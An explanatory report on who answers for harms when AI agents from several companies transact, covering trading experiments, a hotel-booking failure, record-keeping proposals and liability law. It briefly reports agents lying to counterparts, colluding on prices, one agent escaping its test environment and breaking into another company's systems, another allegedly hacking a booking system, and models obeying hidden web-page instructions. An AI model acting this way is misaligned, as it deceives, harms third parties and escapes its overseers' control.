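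In Anthropic's Project Deal, AI agents traded people's actual belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then negotiated for a week without asking anyone to approve a deal. The agents agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. Participants generally considered the deals fair, but one agent falsely claimed to have been busy moving into a new home.

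Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, two of which randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices.

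However, the real exchange used Opus for everyone, so the finding that weaker agents get worse prices depends on deals that nobody carried out, though participants did not know at the time which market was real. Project Deal is good evidence that agents can complete small sales between cooperative colleagues, but much weaker evidence about hotels and travel companies, whose agents would have more to gain from misleading each other. If the disadvantage does carry over, complaints may not reveal it, because the people with weaker agents did not seem to notice.

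### Collusion without an agreement

Sellers' agents can collude at customers' expense. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, bought at the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Economists call such price matching tacit collusion when it keeps prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement.

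Matching prices alone do not prove collusion. If sellers have identical costs, fierce competition also leads to identical prices, close to the wholesale cost. How far prices stayed above that cost matters more, but Anthropic gives no figure for the version without communication. The agents also ran on one company's models, so similar reasoning may have led them to the same price independently. Real hotels have different costs and rooms, and their agents may use different models, which should make a common price harder to find.

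Forbidding hotels' agents to message each other would not rule out collusion, since each hotel has to publish its prices to attract guests. To detect collusion, a marketplace or competition authority would have to compare prices with costs across many hotels over time.

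## Why is it hard to trace a harm to someone who must answer for it?

A harm that passes through several companies' agents can be hard to trace because many parties contributed to it, because each company records only what happens on its own systems, or because no single agent caused it. Better records solve most of the second problem and some of the first, but they help little when no single agent is the cause.

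An investigator also has to establish both which agent produced the outcome and who authorised that agent. Reid and colleagues call these causal attribution and principal attribution. An investigator can establish one without the other, for example by identifying the faulty agent but finding that it ran on an account shared by several teams, with no record of which team gave it the job.

### The hotel booking, log by log

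Suppose that the traveller's request for a refundable room under 600 euros went wrong as follows:

1. The assistant sends the search agent the dates and both conditions, along with a payment token, a code that lets its holder charge the traveller's card. The token has no spending limit.
2. The search agent compares dozens of hotels, and its software condenses the growing conversation to save space. The summary keeps the city and dates but omits both conditions.
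3. Working from the summary, the search agent asks the hotel's booking agent for a double room for two nights.
4. The booking agent offers its last room, at 900 euros with no refund. The search agent accepts and hands over the token.
5. The payment service checks the token and charges the card.

The fault in step 2 is ordinary. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that condensing an agent's context can remove subtle constraints, and that cutting off the oldest part can remove the user's most important facts.

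| Party | What its log contains | What it can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's provider | The traveller's request, the message repeating both conditions, and the final confirmation | "We passed on every condition." |
| Search company | The full request, the hotel's offer and the acceptance, plus the summary if the company keeps such text | "We booked the right dates, and the token we received had no limit." |
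| Hotel chain | A request with no conditions, its own offer, and the acceptance | "We stated the price and terms, and an authenticated client accepted them." |
| Payment service | The token, the amount, the hotel's account and the time | "The token was valid and the amount matched the hotel's bill." |

The search company's system lost the refund condition between the message it received and the message it sent. An outsider could establish this without the search company's help by comparing the assistant provider's copy of the first message with the hotel's copy of the second. But nobody normally holds both copies, and under A2A the two messages belong to tasks with different identifiers.

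Only the search company can find out why the condition disappeared. If it has discarded the summary, its engineers may be unable to tell whether the summary was bad or the model received both conditions and failed to apply them, and these two faults need different repairs.

### Many hands

The search company made the most obvious mistake, but each of the others could have prevented the charge. The assistant's provider could have limited the token, the hotel could have asked for the traveller's own confirmation, and the payment service could have refused tokens without a limit. This is the problem of many hands, one of four barriers to accountability in computing that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, apply all four to machine learning:

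- **Many hands** make it unclear whose action caused the harm.
- **"Bugs"** become an excuse when developers treat errors as a natural hazard of software.
- **The computer as scapegoat** takes the blame, although it has no moral agency.
- **Ownership without liability** lets companies profit from software while their terms of use disclaim responsibility for it.

Nissenbaum drew on Joel Feinberg's theory that people deserve blame for a harm when they caused it through some faulty action. It is hard to tell who caused a harm when many people contributed to it, and calling the failure a bug obscures the fault. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning has made bugs a more plausible excuse, because even a good statistical model makes some errors. The search company might say that its summaries omit a detail once in a hundred jobs and that this was the one. That could well be true, but it would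 not explain why the company let an agent spend money based on an unchecked summary.

Bovens sets out four ways for a forum, the body entitled to demand an explanation, to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the whole organisation to account, start with the person at the top, pick any member to answer for all, or judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens had public bodies in mind, and the strategies work less well across companies. If the search company is treated as a single actor, the traveller doesn't have to identify an engineer, but must still choose among four companies. Making any one company answer for everything is convenient for the traveller but unfair to the payment service. Judging each company by its contribution is fairest, but the evidence needed to do so is missing.

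Starting at the top of the chain adapts best to AI agents. In parliamentary government, Bovens observes, accountability runs back along the chain of delegation, from civil servant to minister to parliament to voters. The hotel could likewise answer to the search company, the search company to the assistant's provider, and the provider to the traveller, who would have only one company to deal with. This fails if two neighbouring companies in the chain have no contract with each other, or if one has gone out of business.

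Bovens also describes a problem of many eyes, in which several forums judge the same conduct by different standards. A card network may ask the hotel whether the payment was valid, while a consumer authority asks whether the traveller saw the cancellation terms. The hotel can satisfy the card network but not the consumer authority. The traveller has probably never heard of the search company and may have no forum that can question it.

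### Records that stop at the company's boundary

In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, then began to reconstruct it from a record of the agent's actions. OpenAI, which had a record of the run that produced those actions, separately noticed something odd in one of its evaluations. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the source became clear only when the two investigations connected, because nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

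Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can solve individual cases by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. They worry that agents can cause incidents faster than people can investigate them, because each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations.

Legal duties to keep logs do not connect one company's records to another's. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but only the logs under their own control. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the Act prescribes no minimum content for those logs for nearly every listed class of high-risk use. The Act also treats a pipeline of several services as one system with one provider. A hotel booking would probably not count as high-risk. Even if it did, all four companies could comply and still be unable to show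 an investigator where the refund condition was lost.

### Outcomes that no single agent caused

Suppose thousands of assistants are watching hotel prices. One hotel cuts its price slightly, and they all switch to it. Its pricing agent detects the surge and raises the price, so the assistants move to the next hotel, which also raises its price. Reid and colleagues describe this cycle for insurance and energy, where many customers' agents may choose among a few sellers. They compare it to the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading helped to briefly wipe roughly $1 trillion off American share values.

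Travellers caught in such a cycle could pay far more than usual, even though every assistant chose the cheapest room and every hotel responded to demand. An investigator with complete logs could reconstruct each step and still find no mistake. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and say the investigator can attribute the outcome only to the participating agents as a group.

Blaming "the system" is also a tempting excuse. The hotel booking contains a fault that an investigator can locate, although the four companies' statements make it look like a harm that nobody caused. A company should have to produce its part of the record before it can blame "the system".

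### The moral crumple zone

When the cause of a harm is unclear, blame often falls on the nearest person, even if they had little control over what happened. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water in the steam generators. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. Elish does not deny that the operators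 made serious mistakes, but objects to an explanation that leaves out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

In the hotel case, the nearest person is the traveller. Suppose the assistant had displayed "Hotel found. Book it?" and the traveller had tapped "yes". All four companies could point to that tap as consent, even though the screen showed neither the price nor the terms. The same could happen to an employee who approves hundreds of bookings an hour.

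Elish analyses a few well-known accidents, so the article shows how blame can shift in this way but not how often it does. Nissenbaum's scapegoat is the opposite error, in which people blame the machine instead of a person. Either way, the companies that designed the arrangement escape scrutiny.

### Could agents account for themselves?

Cranefield and Oren propose that agents give an account of themselves. To do this, an agent must keep a trace of each task as it works, covering the relevant facts at each decision, the options it considered, its reasons and the results. When questioned, it must select from the trace, because a person could not read all of it, and then answer follow-up questions about why it acted and what it would have done in other circumstances.

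The agent that demands an explanation has to decide whether an inquiry is worthwhile, judge the answers and choose a remedy. It might impose a penalty, correct the error, arrange compensation or change a procedure to prevent a repeat.

The traveller's assistant could therefore ask the search agent why it had accepted a non-refundable room. The search agent might reply that its instructions contained nothing about refunds. The assistant could then produce its original message, and the two companies would learn within seconds that the refund condition had disappeared between the two agents. Companies could find many ordinary faults this way with little effort.

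The search agent's explanation would still be weak evidence by itself. Reid and colleagues note that a model's stated reasoning does not always match the strategy it acts on, and an agent's owner may prefer a flattering account. A trace recorded as the agent acts is more reliable than an explanation written after a complaint.

Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda and an imagined rescue mission, so nobody yet knows how well such inquiries would work in practice. In their story, the operator responds to a late delivery by ordering drones to map the area more often and postponing their maintenance to make time. This remedy backfires when several drones later stop working.

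### What better records would show

**A shared transaction identifier** is the simplest improvement. The assistant's provider would generate a random number for the booking, and each company that later handled the booking would store the number with its records. An investigator could then match the four logs and see that the refund condition reached the search company but not the hotel. The identifier would not stop a company from altering its own log in a dispute, so it would be enough only if everyone accepted the logs as genuine.

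**Signed logs** make alteration easier to detect. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a log in which each entry records the agent, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the details sent to the tool. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the underlying data changes. Each entry also includes the previous entry's hash, and the organisation signs the entry with a cryptographic key. Changing an entry, or deleting one from the middle, breaks this chain of hashes.

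The protection has limits, because a thief with the key could forge entries and a company could use its own key to rebuild the whole chain. Counterparties can guard against rebuilding by keeping copies of recent hashes. Reid and colleagues add that a signature proves only that the signer committed itself to a version of events, not that the action took place. If the search company and the hotel both signed a record of their messages, the search company could not later claim to have passed on the refund condition, and the hotel could not change the terms it had offered.

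**Provenance tags** travel with a piece of data and record where it came from. A tag on the refund condition could name the traveller as the condition's source and the only person allowed to remove it. The hotel's system could then reject a booking that conflicted with the condition. Of the four kinds of record, only this one could have prevented the charge. But if a language model has to copy the tag into each new message, the tag can be left out of a bad summary as easily as the condition was, so ordinary software would have to carry it between messages.

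**Common incident reports** could reveal a pattern of errors, though they would not settle this traveller's complaint. If forty travellers lose their refund conditions through twelve different assistants, each provider sees only three or four unexplained errors. Pooled reports would show that all forty bookings passed through the same search company. Reid and colleagues recommend that federations require such sharing, because a fault that starts in one organisation may cause harm in another.

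The traveller could use the first two kinds of record to prove that the search company dropped the condition. Whether the company had a duty to pass it on would still depend on contracts and liability law.

### From records to degrees of responsibility

Most automated methods for analysing agents' logs name one culprit, and they do it badly. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, report that on one benchmark the best methods using a language model as judge identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Du and Chen propose a different method, designed mainly for teams of robots. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages that it is acting on. The software discards any message whose effect never reached the outcome, then gives each remaining cause a degree of responsibility:

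ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of messages in the smallest group whose change would have averted the harm, and |W| is the number of other messages that must be held fixed in the test. Suppose the assistant and the search agent had both accepted the hotel's offer, and either acceptance alone was enough to cause the harm. Both acceptances would have to change to avert it, so each would have a degree of 1/2.

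In the hotel case as it happened, removing any one link would have prevented the charge. The assistant, the search agent, the booking agent and the payment service therefore each have a degree of 1, as does the traveller, whose request started the chain. The degrees need not add up to one because they are not shares. They show who was involved but do not establish who was at fault.

Du and Chen therefore add a separate test of whether each party breached a duty registered beforehand. They also flag parties that merely relayed what they received, as the payment service arguably did. If the companies had agreed that an agent must pass on its client's conditions, the search company would be in breach. If they had agreed on nothing, nobody would be culpable under their method. Testing for breach separately also protects innocent agents from being framed. A malicious agent could choose to send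 a harmful command only when an innocent agent's message is present. The message would then be a cause of the harm, but the innocent agent would not have breached a duty by sending it.

In tests on teams of language models solving maths problems, the method made about a third as many errors in assigning responsibility as a language-model judge. It also recovered the correct answers in simulated robot accidents, though Du and Chen built that benchmark themselves. Their guarantees assume that agents influence each other only through recorded messages and that nobody steals a key. Confirming a cause exactly also requires rerunning the agents under identical conditions. Companies that rent models from a vendor usually cannot do that, so they would get a statistical estimate instead.

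### Objections to keeping such records

Cost is the most practical objection. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a taxi that reaches the airport 31 minutes late. Holding the driver to account may be worthwhile if the passenger misses an expensive flight, but in many cases an inquiry would cost more than it was worth. They also warn that each inquiry tends to add paperwork for everyone, including people who did nothing wrong. But a company can store records cheaply and open them only if someone complains, and it can keep fuller records for large or irreversible purchases.

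Manual investigation also takes a lot of work, and it can fall behind as reports increase. Chocron and colleagues cite the public catalogue of software flaws, where submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The American standards agency NIST analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but its backlog still grew.

Companies may also fear that shared logs would expose trade secrets, such as a hotel's pricing rules or a search company's prompts. But they need to share in full only the messages they exchanged, which the other side has already seen. For internal material, such as the search agent's summary, a company can share a hash and keep the text. In a dispute, an auditor can inspect the text and check it against the hash. A hash alone doesn't protect values that are easy to guess, such as a room price, because a competitor could hash every plausible price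 until one matched. To prevent this, the company can add a secret random value to the price before hashing it.

The danger to users' privacy is more serious, because an identifier that stays the same from company to company could be used to compile a record of a traveller's life. A new random identifier for each booking would limit this, as would deleting logs after a fixed period. Chocron and colleagues also propose a way to trace agents without making them reveal their operators at all times. An authorised investigator places a distinctive code, perhaps a hotel's booking reference, where the agent will read it, then asks the model's vendor to search a short stretch of its logs for that code. The method was nearly perfect in tests where the operator did not try to evade it, but it cannot trace agents whose owners run the model on their own machines. It also requires vendors to store what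 users' agents read and write, which is a considerable privacy risk.

Naming a human owner for every agent, as Reid and colleagues recommend, would solve the problem of agents that nobody admits to running, but most of this record-keeping would still be needed. In the hotel case, it would produce four named owners, each with a truthful defence. An owner who cannot see the records or change the system would also be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for harm they had little power to prevent.

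The proposal is most useful when records can't show who is responsible, as when a price cycle harms travellers even though no agent made a mistake. Someone has to agree beforehand to answer for such harms. This could be the marketplace operator, who can slow the agents down or change the rules they trade under.

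## Who is liable under present law?

Because AI agents are not legal persons, liability for their actions falls on people and companies. A user will usually have to honour the deals their agent makes. A company that deploys an agent, whether for buyers or for sellers, is responsible for what the agent tells customers. A payment provider may have to refund a charge that its customer did not authorise. The developer of the underlying model is the hardest party to hold liable, particularly when the victim has lost only money. Courts have decided few cases about AI agents, and apparently none about a chain of agents from several companies.

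### When an agent's deal binds its principal

Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Section 14 allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The drafters were thinking of simple ordering programs, but their definition of "electronic agent" covers any program that acts without human review, including AI agents.

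The statute's phrase is misleading, because in law an agent is normally a person who agrees to act for someone else. Deborah DeMott, who wrote the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, argues that AI agents do not qualify. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026), a review of DeMott's article, quotes its description of agentic AI as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". On this view, the software is not the legal agent of either party, even if it can work independently. A traveller who books through an assistant makes the contract personally, much as if they had filled in a web form.

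Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar position in a 2012 case about an airline's booking system. A customer had typed "still unknown" as the name of a second passenger, and the system accepted the booking. The court held that a declaration made through a computer comes from the person or company using it. The declaration's meaning depends on how a human recipient would reasonably understand it, not on how the software would process it. If two agents read "refundable" differently, a German court would therefore ask what the word would mean to a reasonable person.

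The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Article 7 lets the parties agree on who an automated system's action is attributed to. Without an agreement, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take it. The model law has no force until a country enacts it. Its default rule is less clear for a delegation chain, since the traveller, the assistant's provider and the search company could all be said to use the search agent.

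### When an agent exceeds its instructions

If a human travel agent has authority to spend 600 euros and agrees to pay a hotel 900, the customer may not have to pay. The deal binds the customer if the customer's own words or conduct led the hotel to believe that the agent had enough authority, which lawyers call apparent authority. Otherwise the customer can refuse the deal, and the hotel can claim its loss from the travel agent for wrongly claiming to have authority.

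Treating an AI agent as a tool removes this protection. A tool has no authority to exceed, so the user is bound by its mistakes unless the law of mistake provides relief. This is fair to the hotel, which cannot see the traveller's private instructions, but it puts much of the risk of faulty software on the user.

Article 8 of UNCITRAL's model law offers a compromise. The other side may not rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. For example, a hotel could not enforce an accidental booking of 400 rooms by one traveller. But an order for one room at 900 euros looks normal, so the article would probably not help the traveller. Countries that adopt the model law can also leave the article out.

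American lawyers see the question as open. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that the answer will depend on how much authority the consumer delegated, whether the way they set up the agent created apparent authority, and what confirmations the agent's workflow included. The law firm also finds it unclear whether consumers have agreed to terms of use that only their agent has seen.

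Agency law may still apply to the companies in a chain. The search company is a legal person and can be the traveller's agent even if its software cannot. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed job applicants to pursue discrimination claims on the theory that Workday, which supplied AI screening software, had acted as an agent of the employers using it. As PYMNTS points out, the supplier could therefore be directly liable as well as the employer. The ruling came early in the case, under discrimination law, and did not find Workday liable.

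A court could therefore treat the search company either as a representative that exceeded its authority or as the supplier of a tool that malfunctioned. The traveller might not be bound by the 900-euro booking in the first case, but probably would be in the second. No court has decided which description fits a chain of AI agents.

### What a company's own agent tells customers

The law is clearer when a company's own software misleads a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could claim the reduction after buying a ticket, although another page on the airline's website ruled this out. Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

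The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt also had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

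The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, but a more recent German ruling reached a similar conclusion. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 judgment that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the answers for themselves.

Both cases support holding a hotel to what its booking agent says. If the agent had called the room refundable, the hotel could hardly blame the software. However, Moffatt personally read the chatbot's answer and relied on it. No court has decided whether a traveller can claim to have been misled when only their AI agent read the false statement.

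### Negligence and defective products

People who have no contract with anyone in the chain have to rely on tort law, which covers civil wrongs outside contract. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives an Australian example. A user asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. That person had no contract with the user or the company that supplied the agent.

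Under negligence law, the injured person has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Strict liability removes the need to show carelessness. Axios describes the choice between the two as a core dispute and adds that responsibility can be divided among several companies.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, points out that when three companies' systems interact, the statute does not settle which of the three is liable.

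Srinivasan also doubts that the rule making employers liable for their workers' wrongs can fill this gap, because authorisation becomes hard to trace once agents delegate across providers. If DeMott is right that agents are tools, the rule faces a more basic obstacle, since a tool cannot commit a wrong for which its owner is liable. The victim would have to show that the company itself was at fault, for example by issuing a payment token without a limit.

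Tort law also offers little help with most failed purchases. Courts in the United States and Germany are reluctant to award damages for negligence when the victim has only lost money, without injury or property damage, which lawyers call pure economic loss. A bad hotel booking is therefore mainly a matter of contract, and a traveller who has no contract with the model's developer will struggle to claim against the developer.

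The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also excludes pure economic loss, such as the money a user loses when an agent pays too much for a room. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes a manufacturer liable without fault if a defect causes death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data, such as family photographs wiped by an agent. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

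Where the directive does apply, it addresses several of the problems that agent chains create:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.
- A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.
- If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.
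- A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that come from updates or from learning under its control after the sale.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national fault rules, which differ between countries, still govern claims outside the Product Liability Directive.

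### Developers or deployers?

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that essential gaps remain in liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of AI models. The rules on contract and economic loss support this view. A developer usually has a contract only with the deployer, the company that rents its model. Insure Your Agent, a website about insurance for AI agents, notes that this contract limits what the developer owes the deployer but not what the deployer owes others. The deployer may therefore have to pay for a flaw in a model it could neither inspect nor repair.

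A developer is also in the best position to correct some faults. If a model obeys instructions hidden in a web page, each of the thousands of companies using it can add its own filter, but only the developer can retrain the model. The European think tank interface points to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act as a precedent. That law moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy.

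The case for holding deployers and users liable rests on what they know and control. The assistant's provider decided to issue a token without a spending limit, and the model's developer probably knew nothing about the booking. An article in Lawfare argues that users' responsibility should grow with their ability to understand the risks. Holding developers liable for every misuse could discourage them from releasing imperfect but useful tools. The article makes an exception for systems too complex for users to judge, such as self-driving cars.

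A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes a stricter version. Whoever runs a model would be liable for its actions even if they were not at fault, including a private individual running a downloaded model at home. This would make it easy to identify a defendant, and companies could not avoid liability by using an open model. But a private individual may be unable to pay damages, and a developer that only licenses its model to others would have less reason to fix it.

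The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different faults. The deployer is at fault if an agent has no spending limit, and the developer is at least partly at fault if a model obeys hidden commands. But present law can hold the deployer liable in both cases, and rarely the developer. Deployers could try to recover their losses from developers, but only if their contracts allow it, and a small company has little power to negotiate such terms.

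Scholars disagree about how much the law has to change. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) examines when developers and deployers should be liable in tort. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch finds that AI creates distinctive problems only for complex systems and for systems that benefit third parties, so tort law needs refinements rather than an overhaul. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that liability after the event is not enough by itself for developers of the most advanced models. Because society depends on these developers to find the dangers, Ramakrishnan wants the government or neutral experts to check their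 work beforehand.

In the United States, the White House favours lawsuits over new rules as a way to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether existing law covers agents that go rogue, and that members of Congress are drafting bills. If the experts are right, the policy relies on lawsuits that victims may be unable to win.

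### Duties under AI, data and payment law

Regulators can act even if no victim sues. The EU AI Act divides duties mainly between the provider, who develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it professionally, so a traveller using an assistant to arrange a holiday is neither. A company that supplies a general-purpose model has separate duties, including giving technical information to companies that build on the model.

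The Act applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postpones them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Booking a hotel is not a listed use. The Act also requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but this duty does not cover an agent that deals only with another agent. Breaches can lead to fines, but the Act gives victims no right to compensation.

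Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data. If several companies take part in the same unlawful processing, each one that bears any responsibility is liable for the whole damage and can then recover a share from the others. The victim does not have to work out how much each company contributed, so this is one of the few existing rules that deal directly with the problem of many hands.

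Payment law is also more favourable to users than contract law. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and a bank cannot prove consent merely by showing that someone used the card or token. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A payer who authorised a charge through the seller without fixing the amount can also request a refund within eight weeks if the charge is higher than they could reasonably have expected.

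American rules give less protection to people who hand over their payment details. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but a charge counts as authorised if the person who made it had apparent authority. Debit card protection generally does not cover payments made by someone to whom the cardholder gave the card or access code. Both rules refer to a "person", and no court has decided how they apply to an AI agent.

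In March 2026, four UK regulators, covering competition and consumer protection, finance, personal data and communications, jointly published *The Future of Agentic AI* through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF, 2026). The paper states that an agent's autonomy does not remove an organisation's responsibility to comply with the law. A single shopping assistant could fall under all four regulators.

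The paper is less certain about which organisation is responsible. It warns that the controller may become hard to identify when agents combine data without human oversight, and that consumers may not know which company to complain to. Although it is a foresight paper and expressly not a statement of policy, the duties it describes already exist in law. The law firm Ashurst reads it as a reason for companies to map their suppliers and define each party's responsibilities in their contracts.

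The Competition and Markets Authority went further and published guidance on 9 March 2026 for businesses that deploy AI agents, as Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF’s quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) notes. The authority can decide for itself that a business has broken consumer law, then fine it and order redress. A traveller with a small loss may achieve more by complaining to such a regulator than by suing.

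### May a service exclude a user's agent?

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the first American appeal on whether an online shop can keep customers' AI agents out. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

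On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, as described in WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The browser runs on the user's computer and fetches Amazon's pages. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the court found that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The assistant could not be the intruder either, because the statute applies to persons and the court regarded the assistant as a tool.

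The judges also noted that the statute carries criminal penalties, and that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution. They limited their decision to the meaning of "access" in the anti-hacking laws, writing that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does, and confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

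Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. On the evening of 20 September it began blocking Meta's Muse, citing its conditions of use, and the next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

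A service may therefore ban agents in its terms and try to block them, but it cannot easily use the anti-hacking statute against a company whose assistant works like Comet. No court has decided whether Amazon's contract claims will succeed. If it is the user who enters the site, the user may also be the one who breaks its terms. Few people who send an agent shopping are likely to have considered this risk.

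The ruling may not protect agents with a different design. OpenAI's Dots, for example, would connect to the shop from the company's cloud computers, not the user's own machine. WSGR Data Advisor advises operators to avoid such direct connections. The legal position of two assistants that do the same job could depend on where their browsers run.

### The hotel booking in Germany and California

In the hotel case, the search company's software lost the traveller's conditions, and its agent accepted the 900-euro room and paid with an unlimited token. The hotel had stated its terms accurately. Suppose first that the traveller lives in Germany and the hotel sells to German consumers.

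A German court would probably start by asking whether the traveller made the contract through a tool or the search company made it as the traveller's representative. If the assistant and search agent are tools, the acceptance counts as the traveller's own. The traveller could try to cancel it for mistake, as the Federal Court of Justice allowed a seller to do in 2005 after software had changed the price of a laptop from 2,650 euros to 245. The traveller would have to act promptly and compensate the hotel for losses it suffered by relying on the booking. If the search company was a representative, it exceeded its authority, and the traveller could refuse the contract unless apparent authority applied. The hotel might then claim against the search company.

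Consumer law may offer the traveller a simpler way out of the booking. When a consumer orders online, EU law requires the seller to show the price and main terms immediately before the order, and to use a button or similar function that clearly indicates an obligation to pay. Otherwise, the order does not bind the consumer. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), which concerned a hotel booking, the EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count. Two agents exchanging messages use no button, and nobody showed this traveller the price. The traveller therefore has a good argument, but no court has decided how the rule applies when an AI agent places the order. The usual 14-day right to withdraw from an online purchase does not cover hotel rooms booked for specific dates.

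The traveller could also ask the bank for a refund because the token specified no amount and 900 euros was well above the limit given to the assistant. But a refund would not cancel the contract, so if the booking is valid, the hotel could still demand payment.

If these routes fail, the traveller can turn to the assistant's provider. Under German law, a company that uses someone else to perform its contract is liable for that party's fault as for its own. If the provider had promised to make the booking, it would be liable for the search company's error and could then seek the money from that company. If it had promised only to supply software, the traveller would have to show a fault in the provider's own service, most obviously the missing spending limit.

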